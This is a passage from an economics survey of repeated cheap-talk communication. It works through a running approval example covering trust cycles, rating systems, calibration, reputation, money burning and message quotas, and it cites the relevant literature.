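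Pei (2023), in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, turns this into a short proof that also works for the approval example. At any point in any equilibrium where the receiver might approve, some message must leave his belief below 3/4, because his beliefs average to 1/2. The sender must sometimes send that message when the item is bad. If she instead sent it every time the item is bad, she would lose nothing, because it was already one of her best choices. But she would then never get a bad item approved, so she would earn at most 1/2 × 2 = 1 per period. Her original plan therefore cannot have earned more, however patient she is.

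Equilibria in which the sender lies still exist. Best and Quigley describe "trust cycles", in which the sender misleads the receivers at the most profitable rate until they catch a lie. They then ignore her for a while before trusting her again. In the approval example, she earns 7/6 in each period of trust and is ignored about a seventh of the time, so she averages 1 per period. The receivers get 0 throughout, compared with 1/2 under honesty. Honesty would earn her the same average, so the cycle hurts the receivers without benefiting her, but she has no reason to end it. Best and Quigley take this as a warning against encouraging persuasion where repeated cheap talk is the only source of commitment.

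Their general result is that, outside a few knife-edge cases, a patient sender can earn her commitment payoff if and only if the checks are perfect and her best binding rule never mixes messages in the same state. Honesty never mixes messages, but the best rules in the approval example and for Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor do.

### Revealing less of the record

The sender can avoid this problem by using the random draw described earlier. For example, she could roll a die under a cup and call a bad item good only on a 1 or a 2. The receivers see the die afterwards and punish her only if she lied on a 3 or higher. She never does, so she keeps the full 7/6. The receivers must not see the die before deciding, because they would then reject every item she called good on a 1 or a 2.

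Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, objects that this reintroduces commitment, since a sender who has lied on a 5 would rather not disclose the roll. The objection is right if she reports the roll herself. It is weaker if the receiver lifts the cup, or if she uses a cryptographic commitment scheme, as Best and Quigley suggest, to lock in a number that she can later reveal but not alter. Both methods still need something outside the relationship to hold her to the roll.

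The other solution in *Persuasion for the Long-Run* needs no die and copes with unreliable checks. A third party such as an online marketplace collects the reviews but publishes only a rating, good or bad:

1. A seller with a good rating keeps it for a fixed number of reviews.
2. If the bad reviews in that stretch stay below a limit, the seller gets another stretch with a good rating.
3. If they reach the limit, the rating turns bad for a fixed time, during which customers ignore the seller's claims.

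Customers see the current rating but not the individual reviews, and they do not know when the next test is due. Over a long stretch, chance errors in the reviews largely cancel out, so a seller who lies at the permitted rate nearly always passes, and punishments are rare.

The full record must stay hidden from the receiver. In the approval example, suppose the test covers 600 items and allows just under 100 false reports of "good", which is slightly less than one for every three bad items. If the sender reaches the last ten items with 20 false reports still allowed, she will call all ten good whatever they are. A receiver who could see the full record would realize this and reject the items. If he sees only a good rating, he knows that slightly more than three in four "good" reports are true on average, so he approves. Publishing the full history would bring back the on-path punishments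 and the limit of 1.

*Persuasion for the Long-Run* concludes that coarse summaries can support, without loss, any communication that the sender prefers to one-shot cheap talk, including honesty and the best binding rule. Whoever sets the limit therefore decides how the two sides share the gains. A limit near 100 gives the sender almost 7/6 and the receivers almost nothing, while a limit near zero gives the sender almost 1 and the receivers almost 1/2. As Pei points out, the marketplace has to be able to commit to its system, so commitment is still needed, though no longer from the sender.

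Best and Quigley compare the theory with a 2002 rule that made American brokerages disclose how their recommendations were distributed. Studies they cite found that "Buy" fell from 60 to 42 percent of recommendations and that share prices began to respond more strongly to it. The example fits the theory only loosely because brokerages had to publish how often they said "Buy", not how often they were right. The rule could therefore expose a broker who recommended everything, but not one who recommended the wrong shares.

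### Passing a calibration test

A receiver can also summarise the record himself. In Jain and Perchet's *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024), the sender issues probabilities, like a weather forecaster, and the receiver compares them with what happens. He knows nothing about the process or her strategy. He groups the periods by forecast and asks whether the event occurred about as often as she predicted. Let $n_f$ be the number of times in $T$ periods that she issued the forecast $f$, and $\bar\omega_f$ the actual frequencies in those periods. She passes if

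$$\sum_f \frac{n_f}{T}\,\lVert f - \bar\omega_f \rVert \;\le\; \varepsilon_T,$$

where $\varepsilon_T$ is the margin of error he allows.

The sender can pass the test without telling the receiver everything she knows. Suppose the approval example has 600 items, half of them good, and she knows the quality of each. An honest sender would forecast only 0 or 100 percent. She instead announces a 75 percent chance of being good for all 300 good items and 100 of the bad ones, and 0 percent for the other 200. Exactly 300 of the first 400 items are good, so her forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A receiver who acts on them approves those 400 items and gets 0, while she gets 7/6 per item. If she had announced 90 percent for the same 400 items, she would have failed the test.

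Calibration therefore protects the receiver against exaggeration but lets the sender withhold information. To get the payoff of 1/2 that honest reports would give him, the receiver has to compare each forecast with what the sender knew when she made it, and he may not be able to learn that from checking the outcome.

### Reputation

So far, the receivers have known exactly what kind of sender they face. In reputation models, they think she may be unusually honest, and a self-interested sender can gain by maintaining that belief.

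The starting point is Joel Sobel's 1985 model, in which the receiver does not know whether the sender is a friend who shares his interests or an enemy who wants the opposite. Even an enemy may tell the truth to pass for a friend, as Best and Quigley note in their summary. She does so while little is at stake and lies once a decision is important enough.

Suppose the approval example has two items left, and there is a 2/3 chance that the sender always reports honestly. Otherwise she is the self-interested sender of the example. A self-interested sender will call the last item good whatever it is. The receiver will still approve it, because his belief that it is good after that report is exactly 3/4, so the last period is worth 3/2 to her on average. If the item before it is bad, a lie earns her 1 but exposes her once he checks. She therefore tells the truth about that item if $3\delta/2$ is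 at least 1, that is, if her discount factor is at least 2/3. If approval of that earlier item is worth double, she lies however patient she is. A clean record on small matters is therefore weak evidence about how a sender will report on a large one.

In Sobel's model, a single lie reveals that the sender is an enemy. Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque showed in 1992 that this no longer holds when the sender's own information is unreliable, as it is for a financial commentator who tips shares. Honest commentators are sometimes wrong, so a bad tip does not prove dishonesty. An opportunist can mislead the market repeatedly, losing some credibility each time and winning it back with good tips.

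#### Imitating a sender who keeps to her rule

Reputation can also raise a sender's payoff above the limit of 1. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) studies an institution that makes regular public announcements and has a small probability of being a type that always follows a fixed reporting rule. If the receivers consider enough different rules possible, a very patient sender can earn close to her commitment payoff. The receivers no longer have to punish every lie, because a sender who follows the rule also lies at the rate it permits and still deserves their trust.

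The result rests on a theorem that Fudenberg and David Levine published in 1992. Suppose the receivers give the rule a starting probability of $\pi$ and the sender imitates it. Whenever they expect her to behave differently, what they see tends to raise the probability they give to the rule, so their forecasts cannot stay wrong for long. In a version that Olivier Gossner published in 2011, the expected total of their forecast errors, measured by relative entropy, is at most $\ln(1/\pi)$, or about 4.6 when $\pi$ is 1 percent.

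For the approval example, with every report checked, this limit can be stated in periods. Suppose the sender imitates a rule that passes off one bad item in five as good, which earns her 1.1 per period when the receivers trust her. A receiver rejects a "good" report only if he expects her to pass off more than a third of the bad items, and each such mistake uses up at least 0.022 of the total, so she faces at most about 210 periods of rejection on average. If she imitates a rule that passes off 30 percent, she can earn 1.15, but the limit rises to about 3,600 periods because the rule is harder to tell apart from one that deserves rejection. Trust may come much sooner than these upper limits, but a sender with a discount factor of 0.99 puts almost 90 percent of her weight on the first 210 periods, so the theorem guarantees her very little.

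#### Imitating a sender who dislikes lying

In *Trust and Betrayals*, Pei (2020) finds it somewhat implausible that a sender would mechanically call exactly one in five bad items good. In his papers on lying costs, he replaces such senders with ones who all want to mislead but differ in how much they dislike lying.

In that model, approval is worth 1 to the sender, and every false recommendation costs her an amount $c$ that only she knows. All the possible costs are below 1, so she would always lie to a receiver who took her at her word. Items are good with probability $p$, which is below 1/2, and the receiver approves if he thinks an item is at least as likely to be good as bad. If he knew her cost, she could earn at most the honest payoff $p$. If he doesn't, and the highest cost he considers possible is $\bar c$, the most a very patient sender can earn is

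$$p\left(1 + \frac{\bar c - c}{2p + \bar c\,(1-2p)}\right).$$

When $p = 0.3$, a sender who does not mind lying would earn 0.3 by being honest. If the highest lying cost that the receivers consider possible, $\bar c$, is 0.5, she can earn 0.49. With $\bar c = 0.9$ she can earn 0.58, and as $\bar c$ approaches 1 this payoff approaches 0.6, her commitment payoff. She gains by imitating the sender who most dislikes lying, whom the receivers trust most. That sender has nobody better to imitate and earns only 0.3. The probability that the receivers give to the highest cost does not appear in the formula, because a patient sender can build up her reputation slowly.

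Pei finds that the possibility of a truly honest sender, whose lying cost exceeds 1, can hurt everyone else rather than help them further. Moderately honest senders can then do well by copying the most honest one, so they will not accept an equilibrium in which they lie often. Less scrupulous senders can therefore no longer hide their own lies among those of moderately honest senders. This problem disappears if senders can also say at the start whether they are honest, with no cost for lying about it.

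Pei calls the result a proof of concept because it covers a narrow class of games. It also gives only the highest payoff a sender can get in equilibrium, and there are still equilibria in which nobody believes her. Fudenberg and Levine's theorem, by contrast, gives a minimum payoff that holds in every equilibrium.

#### A reputation for keeping one's word

In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) ask whether simple honesty can guarantee such a minimum. Their example is a firm that announces each period whether it will deliver high or low quality. Its costs vary, so it does best to announce high quality when that is cheap to deliver and low quality otherwise. The firm is either honest, meaning that it always does what it announces, or opportunistic. Customers see only whether it has kept its word in the past.

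The honest firm may earn nothing. If customers suspect that opportunists are more eager to promise high quality, they distrust the promise, so the honest firm never makes it and never gets the chance to prove them wrong. This problem disappears if the firm occasionally has no choice about quality. Suppose costs are low half the time, and the firm can deliver only high quality in 1 percent of periods and only low quality in another 1 percent. An honest firm then sometimes has to make each announcement, so customers cannot treat the promise of high quality as a sign of dishonesty. A very patient firm, whether honest or opportunistic, earns at least 0.46 in every equilibrium, close to the 0.5 it would earn if customers always believed it. Fudenberg and colleagues extend the result to sellers who report on quality they have already observed, provided that effort does not fully determine quality.

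### Forgiving too easily

The threat to stop listening has another weakness when the same two people deal with each other throughout. After a lie, both would rather go back to honesty, which would give the sender 1 and the receiver 1/2, than babble, which gives both of them 0. If the sender expects them to go back to honesty, the threat does not deter her from lying.

Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, look for equilibria in which the players never reach a point where both would prefer to switch to another part of the same plan. The receiver's favourite outcome, in which the sender is honest and the receiver makes full use of her reports, fails this test in every game the paper considers where the players disagree about at least some decisions. Any outcome close to it also fails.

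In the approval example, the receiver can get at most 0.35, instead of the 0.5 he would get under full honesty. A punishment works only if it hurts the sender and leaves the receiver at least as well off as usual, since otherwise he too would want to call it off. He could punish her by approving only a fraction $a$ of the items she calls good, which gives him $a/2$ if she reports honestly. But she could lie throughout the punishment and get $3a/2$, so to deter her the normal arrangement must give her at least three times what it gives him. Full honesty gives her only twice as much. If he also approves a fraction $b$ of the items she admits are bad, she gets $1 + b/2$ and he gets $1/2 - 3b/2$. The ratio reaches three at $b = 1/10$, where he gets 0.35. The punishment is then to approve only 70 percent of the items she calls good, which also gives him 0.35.

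Kivinen and Kuzmics describe two ways to reach a compromise of this kind. The sender can tell the truth and the receiver can sometimes do what suits her, or she can exaggerate a little and he can knowingly play along. Kivinen and Kuzmics assume that each side sees everything once a period is over, including how the other meant to behave, but argue that seeing the facts, the message and the action would be enough. Their argument is about two people who can renegotiate, and a receiver who appears only once has no later decisions to bargain over.

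### What pairs do in the laboratory

Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, tested whether people find any of these arrangements. In each round, the sender saw whether an investment was good or bad (each equally likely) and advised the receiver whether to invest. The receiver then invested fully, partially or not at all, which gave the sender a payoff of 1, 1/3 or 0. Without useful advice, the receiver's best choice was to invest partially. The receiver learned the truth after each round, and the relationship continued with probability 3/4, which works like a discount factor. Each subject played 15 such relationships.

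With these payoffs, the receiver's favourite outcome cannot be sustained. If he invested fully when the sender reported a good investment and not at all when she reported a bad one, an honest sender would average 1/2 per round, only 1/6 more than under babbling. By lying about a bad investment, she would gain 1 immediately and lose only 1/2 in total over later rounds. Honesty becomes sustainable if he invests partially when she reports a bad investment. She then averages 2/3 per round, and a lie gains her only 2/3 but loses her 1 over later rounds. Wilson and Vespa call what he gives up an "information rent".

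Most pairs did not get there. When senders changed partners every round, they lied about 79 percent of the bad investments. When they kept the same partner, they lied about 68 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Wilson and Vespa (2019), in *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, report how fixed pairs behaved in the last eight relationships under several conditions:

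| Condition | Sender truthful about bad investments | Receiver invests fully when advised to invest | Full investment when the investment is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner | 26% | 25% | 28% |
| Same partner, sender's full plan shown afterwards | 32% | 30% | 35% |
| Same partner, transfers allowed | 57% | 47% | 52% |
| Same partner, chat allowed | 80% | 83% | 86% |

Better monitoring barely helped, even though the receiver in the second condition learned after each round what the sender would have said in the other case, which let an honest sender prove her intentions at once. Letting the players chat helped far more. In about three quarters of the chats, players brought up the arrangement with the information rent, and these chats were about 50 percentage points more likely to lead to full investment in every good round. Players mentioned punishment in only 7 percent of them.

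Wilson and Vespa conclude that the pairs failed to agree on how to split the gains from honest advice. The checking formula is therefore only a minimum requirement. A receiver who checks often enough to meet it may still get poor reports if the sender expects him to keep all the gains from her honesty.

### When nobody checks

Every arrangement in this section, from the trigger strategy to Fudenberg and Levine's theorem, relies on someone comparing reports with the facts. If later receivers see only the messages, a dishonest sender can imitate an honest one. In the approval example, a sender who ignores the items and tosses a coin says "good" about half the time, just as an honest sender does.

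Suppose the receivers think there is a 1 percent chance that the sender is honest and expect any other sender to toss a coin. After hearing "good", they think the item is good with probability 50.5 percent, so they reject it. If the self-interested sender then reports honestly for a thousand periods, her messages look like the coin tosses they expected, so they never raise their estimate of her honesty and never approve anything. The theorem limits how often receivers can wrongly predict what they see. Here their predictions about the messages are correct, and they are wrong only about the link between messages and facts, which they never see, so the theorem guarantees her nothing. In *Trust and Betrayals*, Pei makes the general point that these guarantees require receivers to be able to infer the patient player's behaviour from what they observe.

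*Marginal Reputation* (2024), however, finds conditions under which reputation still secures the commitment payoff when different ways of behaving produce the same record, and applies them to a sender whose payoff falls slightly with each false report. A sender who reports by tossing a coin misreports half the items, though she could produce the same proportion of "good" reports without misreporting any. If false reports lower her payoff, she has a reason to save her "good" reports for the good items, and the receivers can infer from the right proportions that she has probably done so.

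## Rewarding and punishing on the messages alone

Suppose the receiver never learns whether a report was true, and the sender never learns what he did with it. The only history they share is then the list of her past messages. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), in *Goodwill in communication*, study such a pair when both are exactly rational and each period's state is independent of earlier ones. They find that an ongoing relationship often helps the sender, because the receiver's reliance on her tomorrow can depend on what she says today, but that it can never restore commitment. In the approval example, the sender can average 1/2, which is more than the 0 she gets from one-shot cheap talk but less than half of her commitment payoff of 7/6.

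### From lost trust to burned money

Exact rationality here means *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which Liu and Yu (2024) define by three conditions in *Money Burning Improves Mediated Communication*. The sender's message must be optimal for her in each state, the receiver's action must be optimal for him after each message given his beliefs, and his beliefs must follow from Bayes's rule. In a repeated relationship, these conditions apply after every history of messages, and neither side may make a choice that is only nearly optimal.

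This leaves the receiver very little freedom. The sender never sees his action, so after every message he does whatever is best for him today. He can no longer promise to approve a few bad items, or threaten to reject items he thinks are good, as he could when she saw his actions.

The receiver can still stop trusting the sender, but only if both expect her messages to become uninformative. For example, they can switch to babbling after certain messages. They can coordinate the switch only on something they both know, such as her past messages or a public lottery, so it cannot depend on whether she lied. The same is true if the receiver is a series of people rather than one person, as long as each sees the earlier messages.

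A message can therefore cost the sender something later. Let $W(m)$ be her average payoff from the next period onwards if she sends message $m$ today, and let $\bar V$ and $\underline V$ be the highest and lowest average payoffs she gets in any equilibrium. If the state is $s$ and the receiver responds to $m$ with action $a_m$, her average payoff from today onwards is

$$(1-\delta)\,u_S(s,a_m)+\delta W(m) \;=\; (1-\delta)\big[u_S(s,a_m)-\beta(m)\big]+\delta \bar V,$$

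$$\text{where}\quad \beta(m)=\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\big(\bar V-W(m)\big).$$

The last term on the right is the same whatever she says. She therefore chooses her message as if she were playing only once and lost $\beta(m)$ by sending $m$. Economists call this *money burning*, meaning that the sender bears a loss that depends on her message and benefits nobody. In a long relationship, she loses future influence rather than actual money.

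She can only burn as much as she has to lose. Since her future payoff lies between $\underline V$ and $\bar V$,

$$0\;\le\;\beta(m)\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\big(\bar V-\underline V\big).$$

The cap on the right is the value of the relationship to her, measured in today's payoffs. It rises with her patience and with how much better off she is when trusted than when ignored.

Kuvalekar and colleagues prove that the repeated relationship is equivalent to one round of cheap talk with capped money burning. The equivalence is exact at each fixed discount factor, so it does not require very patient players. The equation above shows why it holds for the sender's best payoff. If the relationship starts in her best equilibrium, her average payoff is $\bar V$, which requires today's payoff minus what she burns to average $\bar V$ too. Conversely, the players can reproduce any burning within the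 cap by using a public lottery to choose between her best and worst futures.

The calculation is circular because the cap depends on $\bar V$ and $\bar V$ depends on the cap. If the relationship is worth nothing to the sender, no burning is possible, and without burning the relationship may stay worthless. In some examples, that is the only possible outcome.

### What it must cost to say "good"

In the approval example, a sender with a bad item gains 1 if the receiver approves it. She will admit that it is bad only if saying "good" loses her at least 1 in future trust. She takes the same loss when the item is good, because nobody can tell the two cases apart. But approval of a good item is worth 2 to her, so she is still willing to say "good".

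Suppose she reports honestly and the receiver follows her reports. Whenever she says "good", a public lottery decides whether they switch to babbling for good. When she says "bad", nothing changes. If the lottery makes "good" cost exactly 1, she nets $2-1=1$ on a good item and 0 on a bad one, so she averages 1/2. The worst she can do is babbling, which gives her 0. The cap is therefore $\delta/(1-\delta)$ times 1/2, and this is at least 1 if

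$$\frac{\delta}{2(1-\delta)}\ge 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta\ge\frac23 .$$

In the trusting phase, the sender's payoffs from the next period onwards are worth $1/(2(1-\delta))$. For the expected loss to be 1 today, the lottery must end trust with probability $2(1-\delta)/\delta$ each time she says "good".

| Sender's discount factor | Chance that saying "good" ends trust | Average length of trust |
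|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 100% | 2 periods |
| 0.8 | 50% | 4 periods |
| 0.9 | 22% | 9 periods |
| 0.95 | 10.5% | 19 periods |
| 0.99 | 2% | 99 periods |

The receiver gets 1/2 per period while trust lasts and 0 afterwards. With discounting, the trusting phase makes up exactly half of the relationship whatever the discount factor, so his average payoff is 1/4, half of what full honesty would give him.

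The receiver could suspend trust temporarily rather than end it permanently. At a discount factor of 0.95, he could ignore the sender's messages for two periods after every "good", and for a third period about one time in six. A period of trust is worth about 1/2 to her, so losing two of them lowers her payoff by about 1. The average payoffs are the same as before, because he again trusts her for half of the discounted time.

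No equilibrium gives the sender more than 1/2. The receiver's beliefs average to 1/2, so some message leaves his belief at or below 1/2, and he rejects the item when he hears it. A sender with a bad item sometimes sends that message, so she nets at most 0. Any message that gets an item approved must therefore cost her at least 1, since otherwise she would always prefer it. A sender with a good item then nets at most 1, and the average over the two kinds of item is at most 1/2. (If the receiver approves only some of the time, the cost and the net payoff shrink in proportion, so the threshold of 2/3 stays the same. Below it, he never approves anything.)

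The receiver's average payoff cannot exceed 1/4 either. Each good item he approves gives him 1 and her 2, while each bad item he approves lowers his payoff by 3 and still benefits her. His average payoff is therefore at most half of hers.

Strangely, these penalties never fall on a liar. In this equilibrium the sender reports every item truthfully, and the receiver knows it. When he stops listening, it is because she made a claim that a liar would also have wanted to make. Honest communication requires these recurring penalties, and both sides lose from them in half of the relationship.

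Even occasional checking removes most of this loss. With a discount factor of 0.95, a receiver using the trigger strategy can sustain permanent honesty by inspecting about one item in 38. That doubles both payoffs, from 1/2 to 1 for the sender and from 1/4 to 1/2 for the receiver. The receiver gains 1/4 per period, so he would be better off inspecting even if each inspection lowered his payoff by 9, three times what he loses by approving a bad item.

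### Why patience does not restore commitment

Kuvalekar and colleagues conclude that without feedback, incentives from the relationship "can never restore commitment". Jain states more precisely that if the sender cannot reach her commitment payoff in one-shot cheap talk, she cannot reach it through repetition either, however patient the players are.

The equivalence implies that the sender's best payoff equals what she earns from the receiver's actions minus what she burns. Her earnings before burning cannot exceed her commitment payoff, because a sender who could bind herself could produce the same beliefs and actions. She therefore reaches the commitment payoff only if none of the messages she uses requires burning. If she is willing to send those messages as planned without burning anything, the plan is already an equilibrium of one-shot cheap talk. So whenever one-shot cheap talk falls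 short of the commitment payoff, her best payoff with burning does too.

This argument does not use the cap, so it would hold even if she could burn unlimited amounts. More patience helps only while the cap is too low for the burning she needs. The approval sender gets nothing if her discount factor is below 2/3 and gets 1/2 if it is 2/3 or higher, so she gets the same at 0.7 as at 0.999.

Burning cancels what the sender would gain from the best binding rule. Under that rule, she passes off a third of the bad items as good and the receiver still approves, so she earns 7/6 in each trusting period before burning. But she says "good" for two thirds of the items and burns 1 each time, which leaves her $7/6-2/3=1/2$. She is no better off than if she had been honest, and the receiver gets 0 instead of 1/4.

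A penalty of exactly 1 therefore also gives her no positive reason to be honest about a bad item, since she nets 0 whichever message she sends. To make her strictly prefer honesty, they have to set the penalty slightly above 1. At 1.1, she loses 0.1 whenever she calls a bad item good, and her average payoff falls to 0.45. Someone who is unsure how much the sender wants bad items approved has to allow such a margin, which reduces the value of the relationship.

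### When every sender wants the same thing

Burning works in the approval example because approval is worth more to a sender with a good item. Both kinds of sender pay the same for saying "good", but only the sender with a good item gains enough to cover the cost. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) contrasts this with Michael Spence's 1973 model of signalling, in which the cost of the signal varies with what the sender knows.

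The relationship can achieve less when the sender's gains from approval of good and bad items are closer together. Suppose approval of a good item is still worth 2 to her, but approval of a bad one is worth $h$. Saying "good" must then reduce her discounted future payoffs by $h$, so she averages $(2-h)/2$, and honesty is possible if her discount factor is at least $2h/(2+h)$.

| Sender's gain from approval of a bad item | Discount factor needed | Her best average | Receiver's best average | Her commitment payoff |
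|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| 1.9 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 1.32 |
| 2 | none is enough | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

As the sender's desire to get bad items approved grows, she could earn more with commitment but can earn less without it. In the last row, her payoff doesn't depend on the state, and repetition adds nothing.

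Kuvalekar and colleagues' equivalence implies that this holds for every sender with a state-independent payoff. Such a sender ranks the messages the same way whatever the facts are. If one message left her better off than another after burning, she would never send the other, so every message she uses must leave her with the same net payoff $k$. Since burning only subtracts, the receiver's response to each of these messages is worth at least $k$ to her before burning. This condition defines the quasi-concave envelope, which is the highest payoff she can get from one-shot cheap talk, so $k$ cannot exceed that payoff.

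Research on burning money in one-shot games reaches the same conclusion. Liu and Yu explain that the sender can make a persuasive message credible only by burning the whole gain that makes it attractive. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) finds that burning can be very persuasive where cheap talk fails completely, for example when a seller wants a customer to buy, but that it never raises the seller's payoff above the best she gets from cheap talk. Corrao and Dai's *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (2023) gives the corresponding result for costly signals more generally, and the quasi-concave envelope is again the limit.

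These papers assume that the sender can burn money, but in a repeated relationship she may have nothing to burn. In the last row of the table, a sender with real money could make honesty possible by paying 2 whenever she says "good". She would net 0, and the receiver would learn the truth for free. In a long relationship, however, a sender who nets 0 has nothing to lose when trust ends. The cap on what she can burn is therefore zero, so only babbling remains and the receiver learns nothing.

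The broker earns 2 if her client buys fund A and 1 if he buys fund B. Cheap talk alone already earns her 1, so she has something to lose. She can be honest if recommending A lowers her future payoff by 1 through lost trust, which is possible at any discount factor of at least 1/2. She then nets 1 on either recommendation, the same as under cheap talk. The client follows honest advice for two thirds of the (discounted) relationship and gains 1 each time, so he averages 2/3. In one-shot cheap talk he gets at most 1/3. The relationship therefore doubles the client's best payoff without raising the broker's. The claim that repetition adds nothing is about the sender's payoff, so it isn't enough to judge what a relationship is worth to the receiver. Jain, using a looser notion of equilibrium, finds that the broker's payoff can rise as well.

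### Burned money in a single conversation

*Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1998; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2000) introduced the idea of adding burned money to cheap talk. It takes Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the sender wants a higher action than the receiver does, and lets the sender publicly destroy some of her own payoff while she speaks.

With enough to burn, the sender can reveal the state exactly, but she may do better by revealing less. In the standard case, the state is uniform between 0 and 1 and the sender's bias is 0.1. If she burns 0.2 times the number she reports, she has no reason to exaggerate, because the extra amount she burns cancels the gain from any small exaggeration. She burns 0.1 on average and loses another 0.01 because the receiver's action is still lower than she would like, for a total loss of 0.11. She would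 lose only 0.093 if she said nothing useful, and 0.041 in the ordinary two-message equilibrium.

Austen-Smith and Banks also claimed that burning money could extend any cheap-talk equilibrium. The sender would keep all her costless messages and, in states above those they cover, reveal the exact state by burning money. Kartik (2005), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, found a mistake in the proof. To make room for these higher states, Austen-Smith and Banks lowered the first cut-off between messages and argued that all the later ones must then fall too. They did not account for how moving a cut-off changes the receiver's responses, which allows the later cut-offs to move in either direction.

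The claim still holds under a regularity condition that covers the standard uniform case. Without that condition, Kartik proves a slightly weaker version in which the sender stops using her highest costless message and instead reveals, by burning, the states it covered. With a bias of 0.1, she says "low" at no cost for states below 0.3. Above 0.3, she burns an amount that rises from 0.0525 to 0.1925 at state 1.

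Kartik also examines whether burning money can make costless messages influential, which bears on what a relationship can do. Costless messages are influential if two of them, sent with the same amount of burned money, lead to different actions. Austen-Smith and Banks had given an example in which messages were influential only because burning was available. Kartik shows that their example is not an equilibrium, since senders with states between 0.15 and 0.2 would rather imitate one whose state is exactly 0.2. Except in knife-edge cases, costless messages are influential alongside burning only if they are also influential without it. In the uniform case, the knife edge is a bias of exactly 1/4. Above that, burning can still convey information, but costless messages add none.

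The other result is that a very small cap on burning brings Austen-Smith and Banks's model close to ordinary cheap talk. They put no effective limit on burning and left this question open, and Kartik proves the result. A sender can reveal a state exactly only if she burns enough to deter a sender with a slightly lower state, who would gain from getting the same action. With a bias of 0.1, that takes at least 0.0025, so under a smaller cap she cannot exactly reveal any state above 0.1. In a repeated relationship, the cap is small if the sender is impatient or has little to lose. The relationship is then only marginally better than a single conversation, at least where the states and actions vary continuously. In the approval example, by contrast, the improvement comes all at once when the discount factor reaches 2/3.

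In a laboratory test by de Haan, Offerman and Sloof, cheap talk tended to break down as the disagreement between sender and receiver grew, and senders in high states began to burn money to support their costless messages. A model of Kartik's in which senders also dislike lying fitted the data best. If that is right, some real senders would stay honest at a lower cost than the calculations for the approval example require.

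### Penalties that somebody else enforces

All the burning so far is voluntary, in the sense that the sender picks a message and accepts its cost. Liu and Yu show that burning becomes more useful if she can delegate it to a mediator, such as an automatic contract, that turns her report into a message and a charge. She still chooses what to report, but not which message the receiver hears.

In the paper's example, a salesman gets 1 for a sale, and the customer buys if he thinks the product is at least 50 percent likely to be good. The customer initially thinks this probability is 30 percent. With cheap talk the salesman gets 0, with or without voluntary burning, whereas he would get 0.6 if he could commit. With a mediator who can burn up to 2, he gets 0.27, and his payoff approaches 3/7 (about 0.43) as that limit rises.

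When the limit is very high, the mediator recommends buying after every report of "good" and after 3/7 of the reports of "bad". A salesman who reports "good" faces a very small chance of a very large charge, worth 4/7 on average. He therefore nets 3/7 whichever report he makes, and has no reason to lie. When his product is bad, he sometimes gets a recommendation to buy without risking the charge. He could not arrange this alone, because he would always pick the message that makes the sale. The mediator gives him part of the power to commit, but only if he cannot switch it off after seeing his product.

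### Penalties that both sides regret

Players are more tempted to call off a punishment when messages are the only evidence. Kivinen and Kuzmics point out that earlier work on repeated communication, including that of Kuvalekar and colleagues, does not consider renegotiation. In the approval example, after a report of "good" has triggered babbling, both sides believe the report was honest, so neither has a grievance that might make them refuse to return to trust. Returning to trust would give her 1/2 and him 1/4 on average, while continuing to babble gives both of them nothing.

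The penalty would keep the sender honest only if the receiver kept ignoring her just for reporting good news, even though he believed she had told the truth.

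## Holding the sender to message quotas

The receiver can discourage false reports by limiting how many favourable reports he acts on, instead of penalising them. Half of the items in the approval example are good, so he might approve 50 items in every 100 and use the sender's messages to choose which 50. Calling everything good would then gain her no extra approvals, because she could influence only which items were approved. She would want the good items approved, since approval of a good item is worth 2 to her and approval of a bad one only 1.

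Such a limit is called a *message quota*. Renault and colleagues used quotas for a sender who sees what the receiver does. Jain shows that quotas can also work when the sender sees nothing of what the receiver does. Honest reporting under a quota gives the sender a payoff of almost 1 and the receiver almost 1/2, twice what each gets when every report of "good" puts future trust at risk.

### Linking many decisions

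The general idea comes from *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007), which studies groups whose members know their own preferences and have reason to exaggerate them. In one example, two people choose between options *a* and *b*. Each prefers one of the options, either strongly (by 2) or weakly (by 1), and each person's four possible preferences are equally likely. Ideally, the option with the larger total benefit would win. But if strong preferences beat weak ones, both people will claim a strong preference, so a single decision can do no better than a vote with a coin toss to break ties.

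The group can do better by linking two such decisions. The rules can allow each person to claim a strong preference only once, which amounts to asking which decision they care about more. Nobody gains by answering that falsely. With more decisions, the rules require each person to announce every preference as often as it is expected to occur, for example a strong preference for *a* in a quarter of the cases and a weak one in another quarter. The group then treats the announcements as true. Over many decisions, people's actual preferences occur about as often as expected, so someone who is as truthful as the quota allows has to misreport only a small share of their preferences.

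Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that quotas work for a large class of problems. As the number of independent decisions grows, the outcomes approach those the group would choose if it knew everyone's preferences. The target rule has to be efficient, meaning that no other rule would raise one person's expected payoff without lowering somebody else's. Efficiency ensures that a person can't gain by swapping two announcements. A swap leaves the overall mix of announcements unchanged, so the others do as well on average as before. If it also made the person better off, the original rule could not have been efficient.

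Message quotas also help with a bargaining problem that no mechanism for a single decision can solve. A buyer and a seller each have one of five equally likely valuations, and they should trade whenever the buyer's is higher. If each must announce every valuation in exactly a fifth of many such deals, they reach the right decision in nearly all of them. Robert Townsend applied the same idea to insurance in 1982 by limiting how often a person could claim to have had a low income.

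Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, found that the original definition of approximate truthfulness set too tight a limit on the number of lies. With a looser limit, the theorem holds and the share of lies still shrinks to zero.

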